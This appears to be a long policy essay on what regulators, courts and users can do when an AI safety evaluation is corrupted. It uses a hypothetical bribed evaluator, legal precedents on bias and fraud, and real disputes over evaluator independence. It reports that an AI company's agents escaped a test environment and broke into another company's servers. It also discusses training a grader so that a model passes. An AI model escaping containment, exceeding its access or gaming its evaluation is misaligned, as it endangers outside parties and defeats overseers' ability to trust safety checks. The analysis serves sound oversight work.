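| Connecticut's pilot (April version) | The clearance stands until someone withdraws it | The verification lasts until the IVO revokes it, but a developer that was itself at fault cannot use it in court |
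| White House accord | None | The accord creates no clearance with legal effect |

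## Where bribery ends and conflict of interest, pressure and capture begin

Before using any of these rules against T3, an authority would have to show that something was wrong with Oxbow's evaluation. The $150,000 bribe makes that easy. Suppose instead that nobody paid a bribe, but Oxbow earned 60% of its income from Tarn, the lead evaluator owned $20,000 of Tarn's shares, and in March a Tarn manager remarked that Oxbow might lose next year's contract if the report was late. Many people would distrust the report, although possibly nobody broke a law.

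The proof needed to find that an evaluation was corrupted depends partly on the consequences of that finding. If corruption means the clearance was never valid, the finding makes six months of sales unlawful, so the proof should be strong. If the clearance stands until an authority withdraws it, a weaker suspicion can be enough to open an inquiry. A weak suspicion can also be enough if only material faults count, because harmless ties will be disregarded later.

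### From a proven bribe to an appearance of bias

Bribery is the hardest of the four to prove because the accuser has to show that somebody gave or promised the evaluator a benefit in order to influence the evaluation. That usually takes bank records, messages or a confession. The manager's remark in March would count as bribery only if it was really an offer of next year's contract in return for a pass.

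A direct financial interest is easier to show, because it requires no proof of intent. Since *Tumey*, the case of the mayor who earned $12 per conviction, American judges have had to step aside if they have a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in a case. The evaluator's shares would meet that test if $20,000 is a substantial sum to the evaluator. Whether Oxbow's dependence on Tarn would meet it is less clear, since Tarn pays the same fee whether T3 passes or fails.

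English law has extended this automatic rule beyond money. In November 1998 Britain's highest court ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, was not immune from arrest. It then emerged that Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, chaired a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. He had no financial stake, but the court set its ruling aside. In reasons published in January 1999, it held that judges are automatically disqualified if they are involved with a party in promoting the same cause, so it did not have to decide whether Hoffmann appeared biased.

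*Caperton* concerned a judge with no direct stake of either kind. A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million to Hugh Caperton, who went bankrupt after the A.T. Massey Coal Company cancelled a contract with him. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, then spent about $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, which was to hear the appeal. Benjamin refused to step aside and voted with the majority to overturn the award.

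In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that Justice Benjamin should not have taken part. The majority found a serious risk of bias, given ordinary human weakness, but did not find that he was actually biased. The risk arose because a person with a stake in the case had "a significant and disproportionate influence" in putting him on it. The majority called the case exceptional and said that most campaign donations would not create such a risk. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions that he thought the majority's test left open.

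Taken literally, the majority's words describe most AI evaluations. Blankenship helped to elect one judge out of five, whereas Tarn alone picked Oxbow. Tarn could answer that an evaluator is less like a judge than like an arbitrator, whom the parties are expected to choose. But both sides have a say in choosing an arbitrator, and only one side chose Oxbow.

The loosest test is how things would look to a sensible outsider, and the leading case on it concerns an auditor. John Magill audited Westminster City Council in London, which had sold homes at a discount that cost it £31 million. He concluded that the council's former leader, Shirley Porter, was guilty of wilful misconduct and should repay the money. Porter objected that Magill had given a press conference during the investigation. In the House of Lords case *Porter v Magill* (2001), Lord Hope asked whether a "fair-minded and informed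 observer" who had considered the facts would see a real possibility of bias. The judges decided the observer would not, and the finding against Porter stood.

Because this observer knows the facts, a bad first impression is not enough. In 2008 the same court rejected a Palestinian woman's complaint about a judge who belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers. The association's magazine had published articles hostile to the Palestine Liberation Organisation, but nothing suggested that the judge shared those views. Working relationships can be a stronger ground for complaint. In a 2003 case, a barrister who had served as a part-time judge argued an appeal before a tribunal whose lay members might have sat with the barrister in that role. The court thought an observer would see a real possibility of unconscious bias. An Oxbow evaluator who had recently worked with Tarn's safety team would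 raise a similar worry.

| Test | What the accuser must show | What might meet it at Oxbow |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bribe | Somebody gave or promised a benefit to influence the evaluation | The $150,000 |
| Direct financial interest | The evaluator had a substantial personal stake in the result | The $20,000 of shares |
| Serious risk of actual bias | In the circumstances, an ordinary person would probably be swayed | The 60% of income together with the manager's remark |
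| Appearance of bias | An informed observer would see a real possibility of bias | The manager's remark alone, or a recent job at Tarn |

When a judge fails a test for something less serious than bribery, someone else usually makes a new decision. That doesn't mean the old decision was wrong. After *Caperton*, the West Virginia court replaced Benjamin and ruled for Massey again. New judges in the Pinochet case also allowed his extradition, though on much narrower grounds. For T3, the equivalent would be a second evaluation by another firm, with a suspension in the meantime if the suspicion is serious.

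### Why capture fits none of these tests

These tests all examine one decision by one decision-maker, whereas capture develops over many. Suppose Oxbow's evaluation of T3 was its eighth for Tarn, counting updates to earlier models. Oxbow ran 40 tests the first time, and each later time it agreed to drop two that Tarn's engineers considered redundant, so it ran only 26 on T3. Each cut was defensible, and a different person at Oxbow may have approved each one. Nobody could point to a payment, a culprit or the day Oxbow stopped being independent. The judges in *Ivy Sports*, who wanted a clear legal or ethical violation, would have found none.

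Statistics might reveal the problem. If Oxbow had passed 48 of its last 50 models while other firms passed about 38 of 50 similar ones, Oxbow would need to explain the difference. But nobody could tell from those figures which of the 48 clearances were wrong, or whether T3's was among them.

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how capture and ordinary deceit can occur together. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had delegated much of the safety work to employees whom Boeing paid and managed, as the law allowed. A congressional committee later found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. Prosecutors also alleged that Boeing had misled the FAA about a new automated flight-control system. The system was linked to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, according to WTOP News'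 *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had required new pilot training. It did not annul the certificate, even though the deceit was material by any ordinary standard. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer says they proved in court that Boeing's lies directly harmed the people on board, because honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes.

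The criminal case dealt only with the deceit. The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company met conditions. In 2024 it decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Under a new deal in May 2025, Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that O'Connor thought the new deal failed to secure the necessary accountability, but held that he had no power to stop it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the families' case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

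The FAA has tried to punish pressure as a separate violation. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million fine against Boeing for several violations, including interfering with the independence of safety officials. The delegation itself was legal, so nobody could charge Boeing with it. If delegation weakened the 737 MAX's certificate, it may also have weakened the certificates of other aircraft that have flown safely for years, and a rule that voided certificates for capture would have to cover those too. It makes more sense to respond to capture by changing who does the checking and re-examining the riskiest products first.

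### Two disputes involving OpenAI

No one has proved that a bribe or a conflict of interest corrupted an AI safety clearance. Two disputes involving OpenAI are similar enough to test the rules on, although neither was about a clearance.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had achieved a record score on it. By January 2025 critics were complaining that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have insisted on more openness. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping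 some back for independent tests. An OpenAI researcher said the company had downloaded the problems only after finalizing o3's training data.

On these facts there was no bribe. OpenAI paid for a test, and nobody has shown that the payment depended on a score. The main worry was that OpenAI had seen the test problems, not that Epoch would mark o3 generously, and tests for evaluator bias would not detect that. The observer in *Porter* might still have seen a real possibility of bias in December 2024, mainly because the funding had been secret. Publishing the arrangement and testing models on the problems OpenAI had not seen would remove most of that concern.

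Epoch AI now publishes its larger commercial relationships in *Our funding*, which lists further FrontierMath work for OpenAI in 2026 and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. A small holding in a diversified portfolio gives Epoch little reason to favour any one developer, although a judge with shares in a company could not hear that company's case.

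The other dispute began in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That summer OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI had given was his communication with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

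OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

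Even on the researchers' account, nobody tried to bribe METR. METR published its report on the break-in in late August, before the dismissals, so they cannot have changed it. The risk is to later evaluations. If OpenAI's staff now think that speaking frankly to an assessor could get them fired, METR may hear less, and its findings may be too favourable even if its own staff are impartial. Testing the evaluator for bias would not catch this. A rule for AI should therefore also cover whether the developer punished or frightened people who gave the evaluator information.

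The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. But the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. Thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### What evaluators say about their own ties

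METR depends on donations, but says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder once described accepting their donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). AI companies still give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

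METR's own reports suggest that its dependence on access matters more than money. Its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text (METR (2026)). In a separate pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove confidential information about themselves, and any company could have left without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good relations with the companies affected how hard METR resisted redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

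That is unusually candid, and it comes close to describing how capture might begin. METR has no financial reason to please OpenAI, but an evaluator can't keep evaluating a company's models if the company stops inviting it.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market price. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Its November agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

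Accenture has the most obvious commercial tie. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm to evaluate its models from inside the company, and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and others signed in September, says that such evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators that own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet Anthropic's criteria but fail the letter's.

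Developers have also sought control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

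### Would a loose test disqualify everyone?

An authority that held evaluators to the standard for judges would probably have to reject most of them. Apollo and Accenture take money from the companies they assess, METR depends on those companies for access, and a developer's own safety team works for the developer. Disqualifying them all would leave either no evaluations or evaluations by people who know little about the technology. American federal judges have faced the same problem in disputes about their own pay, and have ruled on them because every other federal judge had the same stake.

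The usual reply is that disclosure is enough to deal with some financial ties. Universities take this approach. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to report certain financial interests so that the university can decide whether there is a conflict. A conflict does not imply wrongdoing, and the researcher may be able to keep the interest and still do the work, though some conflicts must be eliminated. Similarly, if Oxbow had disclosed on the first page of its report that 60% of its income came from Tarn, the hospital group could have asked for a second opinion before buying T3.

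Disclosure works best for ordinary fees, free model access and past jobs, because readers can allow for them. It helps much less with a developer's veto. METR's notice about GPT-5.6 Sol warns readers that something may be missing, but they cannot tell what. If a company quietly leaves an evaluation halfway through, there may be no report to attach a warning to. Payment that depends on the result should be illegal, since no reader could work out how much it had changed the findings.

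In court, a party who learns of a judge's interest can often agree to go ahead anyway. The hospital group could make a similar choice about Oxbow, but that choice isn't open to its patients or to anyone who might die from a weapon that T3 helped to build. The authority therefore should not treat a disclosed tie as harmless merely because Tarn's customers accepted it. For tests of catastrophic risk, it could require a second evaluation whenever an informed observer would doubt the first, and withdraw the clearance only if it can prove bribery or deceit, or if the system fails the second evaluation.

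## What happens to innocent developers, users and other clearances from the same evaluator

The lead evaluator who took the $150,000 also signed reports on models from two other developers, here called Marl and Sedge. Both paid Oxbow its normal fee and knew nothing about the bribe. Suppose Oxbow has issued 50 clearances, 47 of them through staff whom nobody suspects. An authority that has dealt with T3 still has to decide what to do about the other 49 clearances and the people who use the models they cover.

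### The other cases of a bribed judge

Thomas Maloney, a criminal court judge in Chicago from 1977 to 1990, took bribes to acquit people accused of murder. In 1981 he presided over the trial of William Bracy and Roger Collins, who had paid him nothing. The jury convicted both men of a triple murder and sentenced them to death. After a federal court convicted Maloney in 1993, Bracy argued that the judge had been hard on defendants who did not pay, to hide his leniency toward those who did.

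An appeals court thought this speculative, because a bribed judge might equally favour every defendant so that the paid acquittals did not stand out. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that such "compensatory" bias would violate the right to a fair trial if Bracy could prove it, and it let his lawyers look for evidence.

They found no confession. In *Bracy v. Schomig* (2002), the full Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed that Maloney no longer deserved the usual presumption that officials do their jobs honestly, but also that his corruption did not automatically taint every case he had heard. A majority let the convictions stand because the evidence did not show bias at that stage. A different majority ordered a new hearing on the death sentences because it thought bias at sentencing was more likely than not. Part of the evidence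 was that Maloney, at his own sentencing, had cited the Bracy trial as a credit to his record.

In 2021 the same court, the Seventh Circuit, required less proof from Robert Gacho, whose case was closer to a bribe. Gacho stood trial alongside Dino Titone, who had paid Maloney $10,000 for an acquittal. Maloney took the money but convicted Titone anyway as investigators closed in. The court granted Gacho relief because Maloney's interest in avoiding prosecution had created an unacceptable likelihood of bias. The ABA Journal's *Defendant gets new trial without having to prove bribe-taking judge was biased* explains that Gacho did not have to prove actual bias.

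If the evaluator was hard on Marl and Sedge to look strict, any honest developer whose model failed was harmed and should get a free second evaluation. If the evaluator was easy on everyone so that T3's pass looked normal, Marl's and Sedge's clearances are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Nobody outside Oxbow can tell which happened, so the authority should have both models tested again. It should act fastest if either evaluation overlapped with T3's, as Gacho's trial did with Titone's.

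Proof that the evaluator was hard on Marl would not settle the matter either, because strictness makes a pass better evidence of safety only when it comes from better tests. In the earlier invented example, an honest evaluation passed 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones. If the evaluator had also failed half of the models that passed, at random, to look tough, 380 safe models and 10 unsafe ones would remain, and a cleared model would still have about a 97% chance of being safe.

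### Two drug laboratories in Massachusetts

Maloney's victims could go to court one at a time. Individual challenges became impractical in Massachusetts, where Annie Dookhan, a chemist who tested suspected drugs at a state laboratory in Boston, had worked on more than 40,000 criminal cases. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), she would group samples that looked alike, test a few and report results for all of them. On at least a few occasions she turned a negative sample into a positive one. She told investigators that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly.

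Rakim Scott had admitted to possessing cocaine after Dookhan signed the certificate identifying it. He could not prove that she had cheated on his sample, and she probably could not have proved it either. The court therefore held that her signature was enough to create a conclusive presumption, which prosecutors cannot rebut, that serious misconduct had occurred in his case. But Scott still had to show a reasonable probability that he would have gone to trial if he had known about the misconduct. The court thought this fair because he could explain why he had pleaded, even though he could not find out what had happened in the test.

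An AI authority could likewise presume that the bribed evaluator's misconduct affected every report that person signed, but leave open whether it changed any result. The Massachusetts court also sensibly denied the presumption to anyone who pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed the certificate, because her misconduct cannot have influenced the plea. Similarly, a customer who bought Marl's model before Oxbow reported on it cannot claim to have relied on the report.

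The court at first expected defendants to come forward. In September 2016 prosecutors sent 20,916 letters to people whose drugs Dookhan had tested. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), the envelope carried the return address of a claims company in Philadelphia, and the letter did not mention the right to a lawyer. Its Spanish version mistranslated the criminal clerk's office as the office of a clerk who was a violent felon. The post office returned 5,767 letters. By late October defendants had filed 20 motions and prosecutors 175, together covering less than 1% of the cases.

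Defence lawyers asked the court to cancel all the convictions. It refused, partly because this would have presumed that the misconduct mattered in every case, and partly because some people might not want to risk a second trial. Instead it required prosecutors to act first, by going through their lists and dropping every case they would not or could not prosecute again. Only the remaining defendants would then receive a proper notice and, if they were poor, a lawyer.

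The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) reports 21,587 dismissals that April. According to JURIST's *Massachusetts Supreme Court dismisses 21,000 drug convictions following chemist misconduct* (2017), another 500 to 700 convictions would probably stand. So about 97% of the cases were dismissed under a procedure that was formally a case-by-case review. Almost nothing happened while each defendant had to start the process. An authority could instead give each developer with an Oxbow clearance a deadline to submit its model for a second evaluation or lose the clearance. Developers would probably let the clearances for many older models lapse.

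At a second laboratory, in Amherst, the court did order a blanket remedy. Sonja Farak, a chemist there, took drugs from the laboratory's supplies and later from police samples, which she topped up with soap, candle wax or modelling clay. By 2012 she was stealing from samples assigned to her colleagues and altering computer records. In 2018 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed the cases in which the laboratory had tested the drugs between January 2009 and its closure in January 2013, including those handled by other chemists. Two assistant attorneys general had also hidden evidence of the extent of her misconduct. Marx (2019), in *CPCS v. AG*, calls the remedy unprecedented and stresses the attorneys' misconduct as well as Farak's.

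The two scandals suggest how to decide which of Oxbow's reports to review. Dookhan seems to have cheated only on samples assigned to her, so the problem was limited to results she signed. Farak could get at everyone's samples, so results signed by her colleagues were also in doubt. If Oxbow's bribed evaluator only wrote reports, the authority can start with the three that person signed. If the evaluator could also change the grader or the test questions that all Oxbow's teams used, every report that relied on them is in doubt. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court similarly extended its presumption to about 27,000 people in cases involving one breath-test machine.

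### An audit firm with 369 clients

In May 2024 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied working papers from clients' earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. At least 75% of those filings contained audits or reviews that broke professional standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban.

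The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) told Borgers's clients to hire a new auditor for anything they filed from then on. The ban alone did not necessarily require them to correct earlier filings, but they had to consider whether any needed correcting. The new auditor also had to audit every year presented in a new annual report, including years that Borgers had already audited.

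This rule applied to all future filings but only case by case to past ones. It affected clients behind up to a quarter of the filings, whose audits may have been sound. It also hit small clients hardest. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor's End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) reported that the firm's biggest client quickly found a new auditor while hundreds of small companies were still searching. The regulator gave 30 more days to some of those that could not file a quarterly report on time, according to *SEC Provides 30-Day Extension for Certain BF Borgers Audit Clients* (2024).

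The same rule would be harsher for AI. A company that loses its auditor misses a filing date, but can usually keep selling its products. A blanket rule for the future could close Marl's online service overnight, and there may be too few evaluators for it to reopen soon. At five weeks each, 49 new evaluations would take 245 team-weeks, so five qualified teams would need almost a year. This is a strong argument for a grace period, like the EU's nine months for certificates whose issuer has lost its designation.

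Case-by-case review can spare the sound clearances, but only if someone carries it out. Whether the authority should review clearances individually or suspend them all depends on how much it can learn about each one and what harm a wrong clearance could do. Case-by-case review seems right if Oxbow's records show who ran each test and the models do office work. If the records are unreliable and the models might help someone make a weapon, the authority should suspend the whole group and let developers earn their clearances back.

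### How many old clearances to test again

Testing a sample can save time if an evaluator has issued thousands of clearances. Suppose an authority picks 59 of them at random, and an independent firm retests those models and confirms all 59 clearances. If 5% of all the clearances were bad, the chance of picking 59 good ones would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%, and it would be lower still if more were bad. The authority can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the clearances are bad.

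A stricter safety standard requires many more clean results. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% of the clearances are bad, the authority would need 299. Even then, up to 1% of several thousand clearances could be wrong, which may be tolerable for software that sorts invoices but not for models that could help cause a catastrophe.

Sampling also saves little when the evaluator has issued few clearances. To rule out three or more bad clearances among Oxbow's 50 with the same confidence, the authority would have to test 31. It might as well test all 50, starting with the most dangerous.

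If one of the 59 clearances fails, the authority can claim only that fewer than about 8% are bad, rather than fewer than 5%. It would have needed a sample of 93 to allow for one failure and keep the limit at 5%.

But even honestly run tests can be wrong. In the earlier example, they failed 5% of safe models, so testing 59 safe models would produce about three false alarms. The authority should have a different team examine the failed model by another method before it widens the search.

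If the failure is real, the search should also widen because bad clearances tend to have a common cause, such as one person, one grader or one client. Finding one makes others with the same cause more likely. When police arrested Farak, an inventory showed only four missing samples, and the attorney general's office assumed that she had been stealing for about six months, but she had begun about eight years earlier. Her car also contained evidence bags with a colleague's initials on them. After one real failure, the authority should check every clearance that shares the same person, grader or client, rather than relying only on random picks.

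It should also read the test logs, because a correct result is weak evidence that anyone ran the tests. According to the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Court Dismisses Drug Convictions in Cases Tainted by Lab Analyst*, about 5.5% of the samples that reached the Amherst laboratory in its last year contained no illegal drug. A chemist who reported an illegal drug in every sample without testing any would have been right more than nine times in ten. An evaluator who passes every model without testing it can look almost as reliable if most submitted models are safe.

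### What a certifier owes to users

The people who use a product usually have no contract with the firm that certified it. European courts have considered what a certifier owes them in a case where the manufacturer deceived it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified as meeting European safety rules. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone.

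Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued the certifier, known in EU law as a notified body. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might break the rules (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). *Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) adds that the court saw protecting the end user as the purpose of the notified body's role, and left each country to decide whether users could sue notified bodies directly.

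French courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable for faulty breast implants. In 2013, a court ordered the firm to pay millions of euros to victims and distributors. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, never the implants themselves. The 2015 ruling would have made about 1,700 women repay their compensation, but France's highest court overturned it in 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In 2021, another appeals court found the firm negligent and held that 2,700 women were due compensation, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021).

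France's highest court confirmed in May 2023 that the certifier had failed in its duties of checking, prudence and vigilance, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported. It also overturned parts of the earlier judgments. One difficulty in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023) was the dates. The case concerned implants that carried the European safety mark from April 2001, but the lower court had found that the fraud began only in late 2002 and that the certifier should have noticed discrepancies in PIP's stock accounts during an audit in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* reports that rulings earlier in 2023 had definitively excluded some other claimants.

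By analogy, if Tarn had secretly sent Oxbow a more cautious version of T3, Oxbow would not automatically owe anything to the hospital group's patients. Its position would change if its own logs showed a different version number from the one on Tarn's price list, because a careful evaluator would have asked questions from that day, as with stock accounts that do not add up. A bribed evaluator is in a far worse position than a deceived one, although the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs could block many claims in the United States. Claims can also take years to resolve, as in France, where women were still in court 13 years after the fraud came to light.

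### How far good faith protects a developer

Marl has a reasonable claim against Oxbow. It paid for an honest evaluation, and if it did not get one, it could seek a refund of its fee, the cost of a second evaluation and perhaps its lost sales. The French award to distributors in 2013 shows that a court may compensate businesses as well as injured users, though that award was overturned on the first appeal. Marl might also sue Tarn, but it would have to show that the payment for T3 harmed a different company's evaluation.

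Winning such a claim may not bring in any money. If each of the 49 other developers had to spend $400,000 on a second evaluation, Oxbow would owe $19.6 million for the evaluations alone, probably more than a small testing firm has. A licensing law could require evaluators to put up a bond to pay these claims. Ordinary insurance might not be enough, since insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

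Good faith protects Marl less from its own liabilities than it might expect. The SEC found that BF Borgers had "caused" its clients to violate securities law, so the clients were in breach even if they knew nothing. *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), a note by the law firm Debevoise, predicted that investors' lawyers would look for claims against those clients that need no proof of bad intent. The importers who had used MotorScience lost their emission certificates for much the same reason.

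It would be fairer to treat fines and the loss of clearance separately. Fining Marl for past sales makes little sense when it could not have known about the bribe, because the fine would deter nothing. But withdrawing the clearance is meant to protect the public, and an unsafe model is equally dangerous whoever was to blame. An innocent developer should therefore not be fined for sales made before it learned of the bribe, but should still have to pass a second evaluation. The same should apply to Tarn if an outside investor paid the bribe without its knowledge.

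This protection needs limits. If Oxbow had finished a five-week evaluation in four days, Marl should have asked why. Dookhan reported results much faster than any other chemist, and her supervisors ignored that sign for years. Once Marl has heard about the bribe, it can no longer advertise the clearance in good faith.

Massachusetts also encouraged innocent people to reopen old cases. Defendants had worried that if they did, prosecutors would bring back charges dropped in return for a guilty plea. In 2015 the court ruled that anyone who won a new trial because of Dookhan could not face a more serious charge or a heavier sentence than before. An AI authority could make a similar promise to developers who volunteer for a second evaluation. If the model failed, they would have to stop selling it, but the authority would not use the new result to fine them for sales they had made in good faith.

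### The first weeks after the discovery

The authority should secure the records before it announces anything, because an announcement gives people time to delete them. For T3, it needs the exact version that Oxbow tested, the version on sale, the grader, the complete logs, and the messages and payments between the two companies. It also needs a list of who ran which test. An evaluator that records a name with each test could produce this list in an afternoon, but officials in Massachusetts had to review about 3.5 million laboratory documents to find the people whose samples Dookhan had handled.

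Suspension comes next, and it need not be the same for all 50 models. T3 is the obvious one to suspend. Marl and Sedge could keep serving existing customers for a few weeks but take no new ones, unless their models have dangerous abilities or the same evaluator was testing them alongside T3. The other 47 models could stay in use while somebody checks whether the evaluator had access to their tests.

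Customers need to hear about it quickly. American companies had four business days to report BF Borgers's resignation or dismissal, and a similar deadline would suit AI developers. The notice should come from a sender the customer recognises, name the model and the clearance, and explain what the customer should do. Tarn could show it on screen to everyone who logs in to T3 and ask them to confirm that they have read it, which would avoid most of the problems with the Massachusetts letters. The hospital group would then know to have a nurse check the order in which T3 sorts its messages. Before the notice it had no reason to do this, and a court should judge its earlier conduct accordingly.

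A firm with no ties to Oxbow can start the new evaluations in the meantime, beginning with the most dangerous models. Until the results arrive, the authority can revise its decision about T3 whenever the evidence changes, because Tarn can cut off or restore access within hours.

None of that works if Sedge has published its model's weights, the files needed to run it. Sedge can take the files down, and the authority can warn companies not to use them, but anyone who has a copy can keep running the model and pass it on. The warning would reach a hospital or a bank but would do little to stop someone who wants to make a weapon. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the authority should therefore require the second independent evaluation before release, while the developer can still withhold them.

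## Whether rules on corrupt decision-makers fit automated evaluators

Legislatures and judges wrote the rules on bribery and bias for people like Oxbow's lead evaluator, who can take money and know what it is for. In AI safety testing, software now does much of the grading. Suppose Oxbow puts 2,000 dangerous requests to T3. At three minutes per reply, a person would need 100 hours to read them all, so Oxbow gives each request and reply to another AI model, the grader, with written grading instructions. The grader labels each reply harmful or harmless, a program counts the labels, and T3 passes if no more than 20 replies are labelled harmful. Staff may read a sample to check the labels.

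A grader can also affect which tests are run. In some evaluations, one model writes the attacks, the grader scores the replies, and the attacking model builds on the attacks that scored best. A wrong score then changes the next attack as well as the final count.

### Bribing the people behind the software

An automated grader cannot be bribed. Section 2 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 applies to a person who requests, agrees to receive or accepts an advantage linked to the improper performance of certain duties. The law can treat a company as a person, but not a program. The "rewards" developers use to train models are only numbers that the training software uses to adjust the model. Training a grader to pass T3 is therefore closer to tampering with a measuring instrument than to bribery.

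The law does cover people who build, configure or run the grader. Suppose Tarn's executive had paid the Oxbow engineer who wrote the marking instructions. The engineer would commit the offence by agreeing to weaken the instructions for money, even without changing a word of them. The same would be true if the payment came through a consultancy or went to the engineer's brother.

US federal law bars public officials from accepting bribes to influence their official actions, according to OGE's *18 U.S.C. § 201* (1994), a summary by the government's ethics office. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, defines "public official" to include a person acting on behalf of the United States. An assessor at a licensed IVO might qualify, but an engineer at a firm that Tarn hired privately probably would not. To charge the engineer, prosecutors would need another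 law, such as a state ban on commercial bribery.

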